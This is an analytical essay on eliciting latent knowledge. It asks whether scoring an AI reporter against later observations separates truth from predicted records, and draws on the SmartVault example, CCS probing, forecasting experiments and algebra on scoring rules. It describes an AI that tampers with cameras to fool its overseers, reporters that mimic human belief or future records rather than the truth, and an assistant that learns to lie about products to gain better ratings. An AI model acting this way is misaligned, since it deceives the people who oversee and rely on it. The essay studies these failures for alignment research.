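# Whether agreement with later observations separates truth from predicted observations

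## The vault example and the idea of scoring answers against later outcomes

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems act as people intend. They worry that if developers train a system to answer questions by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to give such answers whether or not they are right.

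One natural reply is to score answers against what people observe later, which should be a better test than present opinion. People can check a forecast against the weather, and they can check a claim about a vault's contents when someone next opens the vault. A system that repeats current beliefs should then lose points whenever those beliefs turn out to be wrong. But later observations can also be mistaken or faked, which causes a problem in ARC's own example.

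### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators (the devices that act on the room) are too complicated for the owner to operate, so the owner has an AI control them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People judge whether the outcome in predicted footage looks good, and developers train a second model to imitate those judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

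Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, so people can only judge the footage at the end. A sequence that puts a convincing fake on the pedestal, or feeds the camera a false picture, produces footage just as reassuring as one that stops the thief, so the search does not favour sequences that keep the diamond. Such actions are called tampering because they make a sensor reading or other record look right without making what it shows true.

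Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering. It correctly predicted what the camera would show even after the camera had stopped showing the room, which would be hard to do without some internal trace of what had happened. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowledge. One informal sign they give is that a feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and that this tracking is part of why the model predicts well.

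ARC proposes adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" ARC deliberately limits the problem to questions that anyone who understood the situation could answer unambiguously, so that a wrong answer is clearly wrong.

### Two reporters with the same training score

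The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy scenes. A weak AI runs the vault, and any tampering is clumsy enough to be spotted by people, who label each scene with the right answer. Developers then hope the reporter will keep answering correctly in scenes that nobody can understand.

To show how this hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows marking which depend on which. The reasoner uses it to work out the probabilities of things it has not seen from things it has seen. The two nets need not contain the same variables. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

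A direct translator converts from the predictor's net to the person's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports its location in the person's terms. In general, it answers with what the predictor's internal state implies is true. That makes it honest, but it can still be wrong because the predictor can be wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, similarly define an honest answer as the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable, whether or not that value is correct.

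A human simulator takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor's state. It applies the person's reasoning to them and answers with what a person would believe after seeing the predicted observations.

In every easy scene, what a person would believe is also true. The two reporters therefore give identical answers and have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces. More easy scenes will not separate them, since each adds the same amount to both losses. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to lower its loss) would find.

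Harder scenes make the problem worse because a fake diamond can fool the person doing the labelling into answering "yes". The human simulator copies the mistake, and training penalizes the direct translator for disagreeing. The labels are human judgments of videos, so a model of human judgment is, in a sense, the right model of the labels. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider a project that needs a billion labels without a single error. They think that extra care with the few most influential labels might achieve this. Their main concern is that the human simulator and the direct translator still tie when the labels are perfect.

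They note that it would help to have a label that doesn't depend on the watcher's judgment. Their first attempt is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a watcher, and then label the scene using inside knowledge. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits one while the watcher checks three others. A reporter that imitates this watcher now gets the answer wrong, which is progress. But training could still settle on a reporter that imitates a far more thorough watcher, one who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter does as well as the direct translator on the operator's labels, but it still misses any attack that depends on physics no human understands.

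### Waiting for a record

This remedy gets its extra information from a later observation. We ask the reporter a question today, look again later, and score the answer against what we find.

The discovery of Neptune is an encouraging precedent. Friedl and colleagues describe how astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, without being able to see the planet. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted region and found it about one degree from the calculated position. By 1847 anyone with a good telescope could score a claim about Neptune by observation, which nobody could have done in 1845. Friedl and colleagues caution, however, that developers will probably never be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

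Answers are scored against a record, which is whatever is written down as the later finding, such as a sensor reading, an inspection report or the official resolution of a forecasting question. The resolver is the person, institution or program that decides what goes into the record. In the vault example, the resolver might be an inspector who visits a month later and logs "diamond present" or "diamond missing".

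A record is evidence about a fact, but it can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings, until the station's wind gauge jams and permanently shows "no wind". The developers check the answers against a different station, so a capable system learns to ignore the jammed gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. If the developers scored the answers against the jammed gauge instead, "no wind" would score best even in a gale.

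A reporter that gives that answer is a record predictor. It answers with whatever will later be recorded, whether or not the record is true. It closely resembles the human simulator, but it reports the resolver's future entry instead of the watcher's present belief. Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator" for a system that reproduces the verdict of whatever mechanism rewards it, human or otherwise, and they prove results about when training can produce one.

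Besides reading the reporter's answers, developers can examine the network itself. Researchers have methods for finding quantities in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) that seem to track whether a statement is true. A candidate feature is one of these quantities that matches truth on the available checks. Features for "true", "a person would believe this" and "the record will say this" could all do equally well on a given set of checks, and developers would then have to use later observations to choose among them.

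### Scoring a probability

So far the answers have been "yes" and "no". A reporter that gives probabilities is more informative, but developers then need a score that does not reward it for reporting probabilities that differ from its own estimates.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained of this problem in weather forecasting, where existing scores led forecasters to forecast something other than what they expected to happen. His alternative codes an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. Brier summed the squares over every category (rain and no rain), so his scores run from 0 to 2. *Brier Score*, a tutorial for forecast-checking software, uses the version now common for yes-or-no events, which counts only one category and runs from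 0 to 1.

In Brier's example, it rains on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would give the same probability every time. On the 0-to-1 scale, a forecast of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.7² on each of the three wet occasions and 0.3² on each of the seven dry ones, for an average of 0.21. A forecast of 0.2 averages 0.22, and a forecast of 0, which rules out rain, averages 0.30.

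This holds for any probability. If the event has real probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by stating p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states its real probability for the scored event. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines the rule as strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

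Plausible-looking scores can fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists the absolute difference between forecast and outcome alongside the squared difference. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the absolute score averages 0.42 for a forecaster who says 0.3 and 0.30 for one who says 0. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3 can expect a better score by claiming to be certain it won't rain.

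The definition's closing words, "the event that is scored", matter in the vault example because, under the proposed remedy, that event is an entry in the inspector's log.

### Four cases

Suppose the reporter is asked "Is the diamond in the vault?" when the footage ends, and someone inspects the vault a month later. Four things may have happened.

| Case | What happens | Direct translator | Present-day human simulator | Record predictor |
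|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No theft | The diamond stays on its pedestal, and the later record reads "present" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Visible theft | The camera shows the robber taking it, and the later record reads "missing" | No | No | No |
| 3. Hidden theft, exposed later | The robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera; the screen rips before the inspection, and the record reads "missing" | No | Yes | No |
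| 4. Hidden theft, never exposed | The robber leaves no clue, and the record reads "present" | No | Yes | Yes |

The two hidden thefts come from the ELK report, which uses them for a slightly different purpose. The report considers penalizing reporters that wait for the last stages of the predictor's computation. This penalty works as intended in the ripping screen example. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, while the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether a clue will appear. In the report's counterexample, the robber compromises the camera first, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a bad reporter can say so before the theft happens.

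In the paper's version, the screen rips while the camera is still filming, so a human simulator with the whole predicted video would answer "no". In the table, it rips after the footage ends, which is why the column is labelled "present-day". This also shows how similar a human simulator is to a record predictor. If the simulated person watched for another month, the two would give the same answers in these four cases.

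The remedy works in case 3. Suppose the present-day human simulator puts 0.95 on "present" and the direct translator puts 0.05. The record reads "missing", so their Brier scores are about 0.90 and 0.0025, and the direct translator does much better, as it should. But the record predictor also answers 0.05 and gets the same score as the direct translator. Only case 4 separates those two, and there the score favours the wrong one. The record reads "present", so the direct translator's answer of 0.05 scores about 0.90, while the record predictor's answer of 0.95 scores 0.0025.

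For simplicity, the table assumes that the predictor can foresee whether the screen will rip. If the predictor gives the rip a 60% chance, a record predictor will put about 0.4 on "present", while a direct translator that is confident of the theft will stay near zero. The table also assumes that the predictor keeps track of the diamond. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that undetectably corrupts every sensor and feeds in the data that would have arrived had the AI done nothing. Some reasonable predictor designs could then forecast the footage without representing where the diamond is, and even a direct translator would answer "yes".

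Case 4 leaves the question of whether scoring against later records can pick out the truth, or only a forecast of the records. One view is that it can pick out the truth, because errors that come to light later would rule out present human belief and leave truth as the natural candidate. The opposing view is that a forecast of the record survives every one of those tests as well, so waiting only moves the problem from what people believe now to what somebody will write down later. Others grant that the gap exists and deny that it matters, on the ground that an error which no observation ever reveals makes no difference worth worrying about. A fourth view is that checks on how each record came about can close the gap, which would require telling apart different causes of the same reassuring reading, the problem that ARC takes up in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

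## The case that later outcomes tell truth from human belief

Later outcomes can more easily identify truth if there are only a few candidates to choose among. In December 2022 Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, argued that this might be the case with a very capable language model (a network trained to predict text). He supposed that such a model represents a small number of quantities that behave like truth, such as what a person would say and what the model itself treats as true. If developers could list them all, they would need little extra information to find the right one. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought most of the problem would be solved even if developers needed ten bits, enough for 1,024.

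Burns expected truth to be on the list because it helps with prediction. Suppose a text contains several questions too hard for any person, each followed by the correct answer. A good predictor should predict another correct answer next, which it can do reliably only if it represents which answers are correct. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented little more than what a person would call true. He gave about a 75–80% chance that future models would represent truth in a similarly accessible way, perhaps after some adjustment. He also took seriously the possibility that a model might contain a great deal of knowledge without connecting it to sentences, much as a game-playing program can evaluate a position without having words for it.

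### Listing candidates by consistency

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had just introduced a method that could start such a list, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks inside the network for a quantity consistent with the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It runs the model on both and collects the activations. The two sets of activations should differ in at least two ways: one text ends in "Yes", and one text is true. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

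Next comes a probe, a small formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1. That number serves as the probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p₊ and p₋. CCS adjusts the weights to make the following cost as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty, which is 0.25 in that case but only 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The calculation does not use the right answers, and the language model does not change.

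Burns and colleagues report that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five of the six models they tested. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one label, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers averaged 83.7%. When they put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was evidently picking up something other than what the model was about to output, although the prefix did not mislead most of the other models.

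The formula contains nothing specific to truth. In the vault, "a person would believe the diamond is there" also satisfies it, because someone who believes the diamond is there will deny that it is missing. Burns accepted this and treated the features CCS finds as candidates for truth. After finding one, developers could search for another that satisfies the formula but is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until they find no more. But people are usually right about ordinary questions, so truth and human belief are strongly correlated, and this search could miss one of them.

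The method also cannot distinguish "true" from "false". If a probe satisfies the formula, so does the probe that replaces every probability with its complement. When evaluating the method, Burns and colleagues took whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, so no result could fall below 50%. They describe a way to settle this, in principle, without labels, but a few questions with known answers would also settle it.

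### From several candidates to one

Burns proposed a test for the simplest case, in which the list contains only human belief and the model's own belief. Developers would ask questions that only a superhuman model could answer, and they wouldn't need to know the answers themselves. The human-belief feature should be near 50/50, because people would have no idea, while the model's own belief should be confident one way or the other.

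People can also be confident and wrong, like the owner of the vault watching false footage. Burns replied that developers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. That seems right, but the test only removes candidates whose answers are as uncertain as people's. He worried, for example, that a model might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, and the answers from such a feature would be just as definite as those from the model's own belief. He suggested, in a rough sketch, that a model simulating a liar would have to keep track of when it was lying, and that developers might detect this.

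Burns did not propose scoring the candidates on questions that resolve later, and nobody appears to have proposed it in print as a way to choose between truth-like features. Several groups do use resolved questions, but to train models to forecast. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of why such questions are useful. The forecaster sees only what was available on a given date, while the resolver sees what came out afterwards. A judge who rereads the forecaster's material can repeat its mistakes, but the resolver has new evidence. The label therefore contains nobody's opinion from the time of the forecast, and a feature that copies present belief loses points whenever events surprise people.

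The view is most likely to hold if later outcomes are used to choose among features the network already has. Training a reporter on 50,000 outcomes can produce whatever computation fits them. Choosing one of 1,024 existing features takes only ten bits and leaves the network unchanged, so the chosen feature still tracks whatever it tracked before, even on questions that nobody will ever resolve.

The test would not need many questions either. Suppose the model's own belief gives an event a probability of 0.3, which is correct, and the human-belief feature gives it 0.5. The expected Brier score for human belief is then worse by (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it would take about 84 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. Where people are confidently wrong, giving a probability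 of 0.95 when the correct one is 0.05, the expected gap is 0.81 and a few questions are enough.

### When the list is very long

All this assumes a short list, but the list may be long because language models are good at imitating different kinds of writer. A very capable model might represent hundreds of viewpoints, each with superhuman knowledge but different politics or doctrines, and these would disagree in complicated ways. Burns's 50/50 test would not separate them, because each would include definite opinions.

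The list could be much longer. Suppose a model stores facts in groups, such as claims about the climate or claims on which political parties disagree, and a probe can read each group either correctly or with true and false swapped. Every combination respects negation, so 300 groups would yield 2³⁰⁰ consistent features. Choosing among them takes only 300 bits, which outcomes could in principle supply, since datasets contain tens of thousands of resolved questions. But a question about one group gives no information about how to read another. If no hidden theft ever shows up in the answers used for scoring, those answers cannot settle how a feature should treat hidden thefts, so they cannot rule out a feature that predicts what will be recorded instead of what is true.

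Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency check. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a diamond, one can assign the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Each pair of probabilities adds up to one and each answer is confident, so the loss is zero even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

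A probe can find such a feature only if the activations make it available, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In some settings, unsupervised methods picked up another prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes part of the trouble to the subtraction step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. A result in the original CCS paper also hints at this. Burns and colleagues could often recover their feature without the consistency formula, by taking the direction in which the adjusted activations varied most.

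So consistency alone does not produce a short list, although the claim that it does was an important part of Burns's argument. Choosing by outcomes is more promising. A feature that tracks whether a question mentions a diamond will forecast badly, and a few dozen resolved questions should be enough to show this. Simulated characters are harder to rule out because some of them may forecast well. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a useful test bed for this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors only when "Bob" appears in the prompt, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right answer or Bob's.

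### Forecasters trained on outcomes

No experiment has yet used later outcomes to choose between features as described above. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events. For each question, they picked a random date on which the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that an automated system had written and answered.

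They tested on 1,265 later questions. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket's price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

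Calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Training improved both measures, which gives some support to the view that outcomes can teach a model something that present opinion does not.

The last row is less encouraging. The market price summarises what people believed when the question was asked. A feature that matched the price would have predicted outcomes better than the trained model did, so a test against outcomes would have selected human belief. The score would be working properly, because people were the better forecasters, but this shows that such a test selects a model's own belief over human belief only where the model is better informed than people are.

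There was some sign of this on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. In simulated bets on those questions, the trained model won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. Where traders were highly confident, the model did no better than chance against the market. This is a little like Burns's test, because the model added most where people were unsure.

The experiment also shows that a proper scoring rule does not guarantee sensible probabilities. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, takes several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. The division shrinks a rare, very large loss to nearly the size of an ordinary one, so training penalizes overconfidence too weakly. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%,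 compared with 7.9% when the division was removed.

Later studies have mostly found improvements too. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, moved beyond yes-or-no questions to ones like who will become prime minister of Ukraine. Their trained 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter one on 302 test questions. Its calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science questions that were not about the future. This matters because a reporter scored on resolved questions is only useful if the improvement carries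 over to other questions. But better calibration is a modest kind of carry-over. It means that the model's confidence more closely matches how often it is right, and this could improve even if its answers contained nothing people don't already know.

Two newer systems make training more like human forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on a rolling stream of live questions and lets the model search for information during training. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model search, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Its model scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by then. The difference is tiny, and if these scores use the usual scale, both are slightly worse than answering 50% every time. As in the 2025 study, the trained model's lead was widest on questions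 where the crowd was undecided.

There is also contrary evidence. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads can still receive a different reward depending on how the coin lands. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that this kind of noise was harmful in most of its experiments, and that training on the noisy rewards rarely beat training the model only to format its answers correctly. The other studies show that training can succeed despite the noise, at least with enough data and the right method. Choosing between a few fixed features should be less affected, because luck averages out over the questions and cannot damage the features.

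### Where the labels come from

In these experiments, "what happened" always means what a resolver recorded. The 2025 study used Polymarket's final resolutions as labels and gives no error rate for them or for the automated questions. The labels in *Future-as-Label* came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that read news from after the forecast date. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions it could not resolve with high confidence. They acknowledge that the automated process may introduce biases, but they treat its mistakes as noise and do not measure how often it makes them.

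Chandak and colleagues took each answer word for word from a news article. They started with about 248,000 articles and ended with 52,183 questions after language models removed those that were unclear or gave away the answer. When they gave another model the source articles, it answered 95% of the questions as labelled. This is a good check that the labels match the articles, but it cannot detect errors in the articles themselves. A separate model judges whether a forecast matches the label, and the researchers checked by hand that it was at least 95% accurate. *AlphaBet* (2026) rebuilt a dataset of this kind from newer articles for comparison, again using language models to write and check the questions.

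Researchers have estimated error rates for some similar resolvers used to evaluate forecasters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found 4 wrong resolutions in a hand-checked sample of 100 and estimated an overall error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The automated resolver in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) was right more than 95% of the time. About half of its discrepancies came from contradictory information online, which left even the researchers unsure of the answer.

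*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong labels in training on mathematics. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%. A resolver error rate of 5% is well below that range, but it would still be rash to call such errors harmless in training.

Random errors are a smaller problem for choosing between features. If a resolver reverses 5% of outcomes at random, the record will show an event with a real probability of 0.9 happening 86% of the time. A feature that gives 0.9 still scores better than one that gives 0.5, and almost as well as possible. This calculation assumes the mistakes are random. If the resolver tends to make the same mistake in the same kind of case, a model can learn to predict those mistakes.

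### Feedback after the consequences

Outcomes can also help when the score is a person's opinion, if the person gives it after seeing the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. The customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but has to ask the assistant which products have it. An assistant trained on ratings from the end of the conversation can raise its score by falsely claiming that a product has the feature. If the customer gives the rating after finding out what the product can do, the false claim should lower the score.

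During training, a language model played the customers and gave the feedback. One version of the assistant learned from feedback given right after the conversation, and the other from feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. The researchers tested both versions with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They gave each person a utility score of −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with cheaper suitable purchases scoring higher.

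| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share regretting the decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before people learned the outcome, they rated both assistants almost the same. Afterwards the ratings differed by more than a point, so people noticed a problem they had missed earlier. The benefit of hindsight training also seems to have carried over to other tasks. On a benchmark of invented or unsupported claims, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback.

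This is the most direct evidence that waiting helps, but a model simulated the consequences used in training, so they were predicted observations, like the predicted footage in the vault. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as it does not depend on what the assistant told the customer. An exaggerated claim can then raise the customer's hopes, but it does not improve the simulated product. In the test with people, every buyer learned whether the product met the requirement, because the experimenters had a complete list of its features. Outside a shop designed for an experiment, a simulator may fail to predict a defect, and an assistant that hid the defect would keep its good rating.

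## The case that scoring against records rewards predicting records

The problem of the hidden defect also arises outside simulated shops. When developers score answers against a record, the answer with the best expected score is the most accurate forecast of the record. It matches the truth only as far as the record does. A few lines of algebra prove this and show how much worse an honest answer can score.

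### The best-scoring answer

Suppose the reporter is asked, "Is the diamond in the vault?" Let Y be 1 if the diamond is there when the footage ends and 0 if it is gone. Let R be 1 if the inspector later logs it as "present" and 0 if the inspector logs it as "missing". Let z be everything the reporter can work out from the predictor's internal state. Given z, the diamond is there with probability t = P(Y = 1 | z), and the inspector will log it as "present" with probability r = P(R = 1 | z). A direct translator states t, while a record predictor states r.

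The developers can see the log but not Y, so an answer q receives the Brier loss (q − R)². As with the rain forecast, the expected loss is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r).

Stating r makes the squared term zero, so the record predictor has the lowest expected loss of any reporter with the same information. A direct translator's expected loss is higher by (r − t)² on each question, and over many questions its average excess loss is the mean of (r − t)² over the values of z that come up. Y does not appear in the loss, so the diamond's location affects the score only if it affects the log.

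The size of the gap depends on the log's mistakes:

r − t = P(log reads "present" but diamond gone | z) − P(log reads "missing" but diamond there | z).

If the log is always right, both terms are zero and the two reporters tie. If the log's only mistakes are undiscovered thefts, the gap is the probability of such a theft. Mistakes in opposite directions can offset each other, but the record predictor still scores better unless the two kinds are equally likely given z.

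Developers cannot fix this by choosing better questions before they read the log. The extra loss from answering with the truth is a square, so it is never negative for any z, and a different choice of questions only changes how often each z comes up. In expectation, the truth can therefore at best tie with the predicted record.

### Other scores have the same problem

Forecasting sites mostly use one of two scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score. The log score charges a forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On this score, the direct translator's expected extra cost is

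r log(r / t) + (1 − r) log((1 − r) / (1 − t)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the record's probabilities and the stated ones. The negative logarithm of a probability measures surprise, which is zero for an event the forecaster thought certain and large for one the forecaster thought very unlikely. Even a forecaster who states r is surprised to some extent, because the record is uncertain. The divergence is the average additional surprise of a forecaster who states t instead. It is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. It is also asymmetric, because the average is weighted by r, which is how often each entry occurs in the record.

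Suppose a theft is well hidden, with t = 0.05 and r = 0.95. The direct translator's extra loss is 0.81 on the Brier score and 2.65 on the log score, using natural logarithms. If the predictor becomes more certain of the theft and t falls to 0.01, the extra Brier loss rises only to 0.88, but the extra log loss rises to 4.18. At t = 0, the log loss is infinite. A direct translator that is certain of an undiscoverable theft therefore does far worse on the log score than one that hedges.

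Gneiting and Raftery show that every strictly proper score has a divergence of this kind, which is positive whenever the forecast differs from the probabilities of the event used for scoring. (For the Brier score, their divergence is twice the figure used here because they add the squares for both outcomes.) Abandoning proper scores would not help either. Under any rule that uses only the answer and the log entry, the expected score depends on z only through r. A vault that is certainly safe and an empty vault with a perfect cover-up both have r = 1, so the same answer is best for both.

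Weather forecasting has a milder version of the problem. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) points out that when observations contain errors, proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. These scores can rank a forecaster who predicts the truth less accurately above one who predicts it more accurately. The scores can also hide real changes in a forecaster's performance if the quality of the observations changes over time.

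Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, work through the case of an instrument that adds random noise. Suppose the true temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1. The readings then have a standard deviation of about 2.24 degrees. When forecasts are scored against these readings, a forecaster who correctly states a standard deviation of 2 for the temperature gets a worse expected log score than one who states 2.24, the standard deviation of the readings. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, write that work on evaluating forecasts has rarely dealt with such errors.

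### Ten thousand vaults

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the developers score 10,000 episodes. In 200 of them, a robber takes the diamond and leaves reassuring footage. In the other 9,800, the diamond stays put and every reporter gives "present" a probability of 1. By the time of scoring, 150 of the 200 thefts have been discovered and are logged as "missing", while the other 50 are still logged as "present". The exposure rate, meaning the share of hidden errors corrected in the record by the time of scoring, is therefore 75%.

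The direct translator answers "missing" for all 200 thefts and takes a loss of 1 on each of the 50 that nobody discovered, so its mean loss is 50/10,000, or 0.005. The present-day human simulator always answers "present" and takes a loss of 1 on each of the other 150. A record predictor that can predict which thefts will be discovered has no loss. One that can identify thefts but predicts discovery only from the overall rate assigns a probability of 0.25 to "present" for each theft, for a loss of 0.0625 if the theft is discovered and 0.5625 if it isn't.

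| Reporter | Mean loss at 75% exposure | Mean loss at 25% exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Present-day human simulator | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Record predictor that foresees which thefts come to light | 0 | 0 |
| Record predictor that knows only the exposure rate | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |

At 75% exposure, later scoring ranks truth above present belief, as its supporters hope. At 25% exposure it ranks present belief higher, because the log then matches what the deceived owner believes about most of the thefts. When both reporters are confident, truth ranks higher only if more than half of the hidden errors are exposed. The threshold is higher if people have some doubts, because a hedged mistake is penalized less than a confident one. If people put 0.7 on "present" during the hidden thefts and the direct translator puts 0, truth ranks higher only if the exposure rate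 is above 65%.

The proposal to use later outcomes depends on this condition, and it's not clear how often the condition holds. Nobody can calculate the exposure rate from the log, because the log doesn't list undiscovered thefts.

The table also shows that the direct translator falls further behind the record predictor as the predictor improves. When the predictor can recognise thefts but can't foresee which will come to light, the direct translator's Brier score is 0.00125 worse. When it can foresee this, the gap is 0.005, which is the share of log entries that are wrong. In general, the gap can't exceed that share, and it reaches it when the model can predict every mistake. For example, if a resolver gets 5% of its entries wrong at random, a confident direct translator scores 0.05², or 0.0025, worse per question. If the model can tell which 5% the resolver will get wrong, the gap is 0.05,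 twenty times as large.

These are expected scores, and luck can reverse the ranking in a small test. With ten hidden thefts and a 75% exposure rate, there is about a 24% chance that nine or ten are exposed, in which case the direct translator outscores the record predictor that uses only the exposure rate. With 200 thefts this almost never happens. The record predictor that correctly predicts which thefts will be exposed never scores lower than the direct translator, even on a small sample.

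Burns's idea is to choose among features that a network already contains. If those features include truth and human belief but no forecast of the record, scoring against outcomes will select truth whenever exposure is high enough. But a language model learns by predicting text, and records such as news articles, inspection reports and official resolutions are text. A feature for "the record will read yes" would help with that task at least as directly as a feature for truth, so the network seems at least as likely to contain it. If it does, and the feature forecasts well, the test will select that feature.

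### Waiting longer

If the problem is that some thefts haven't come to light yet, developers could wait longer before scoring. Suppose 40 of the 200 thefts leave no trace, and half of the others that are still hidden come to light each month.

| Months before scoring | Thefts still hidden | Exposure rate | Direct translator's mean loss | Present-day human simulator's mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
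| 1 | 120 | 40% | 0.0120 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | 80 | 60% | 0.0080 | 0.0120 |
| 3 | 60 | 70% | 0.0060 | 0.0140 |
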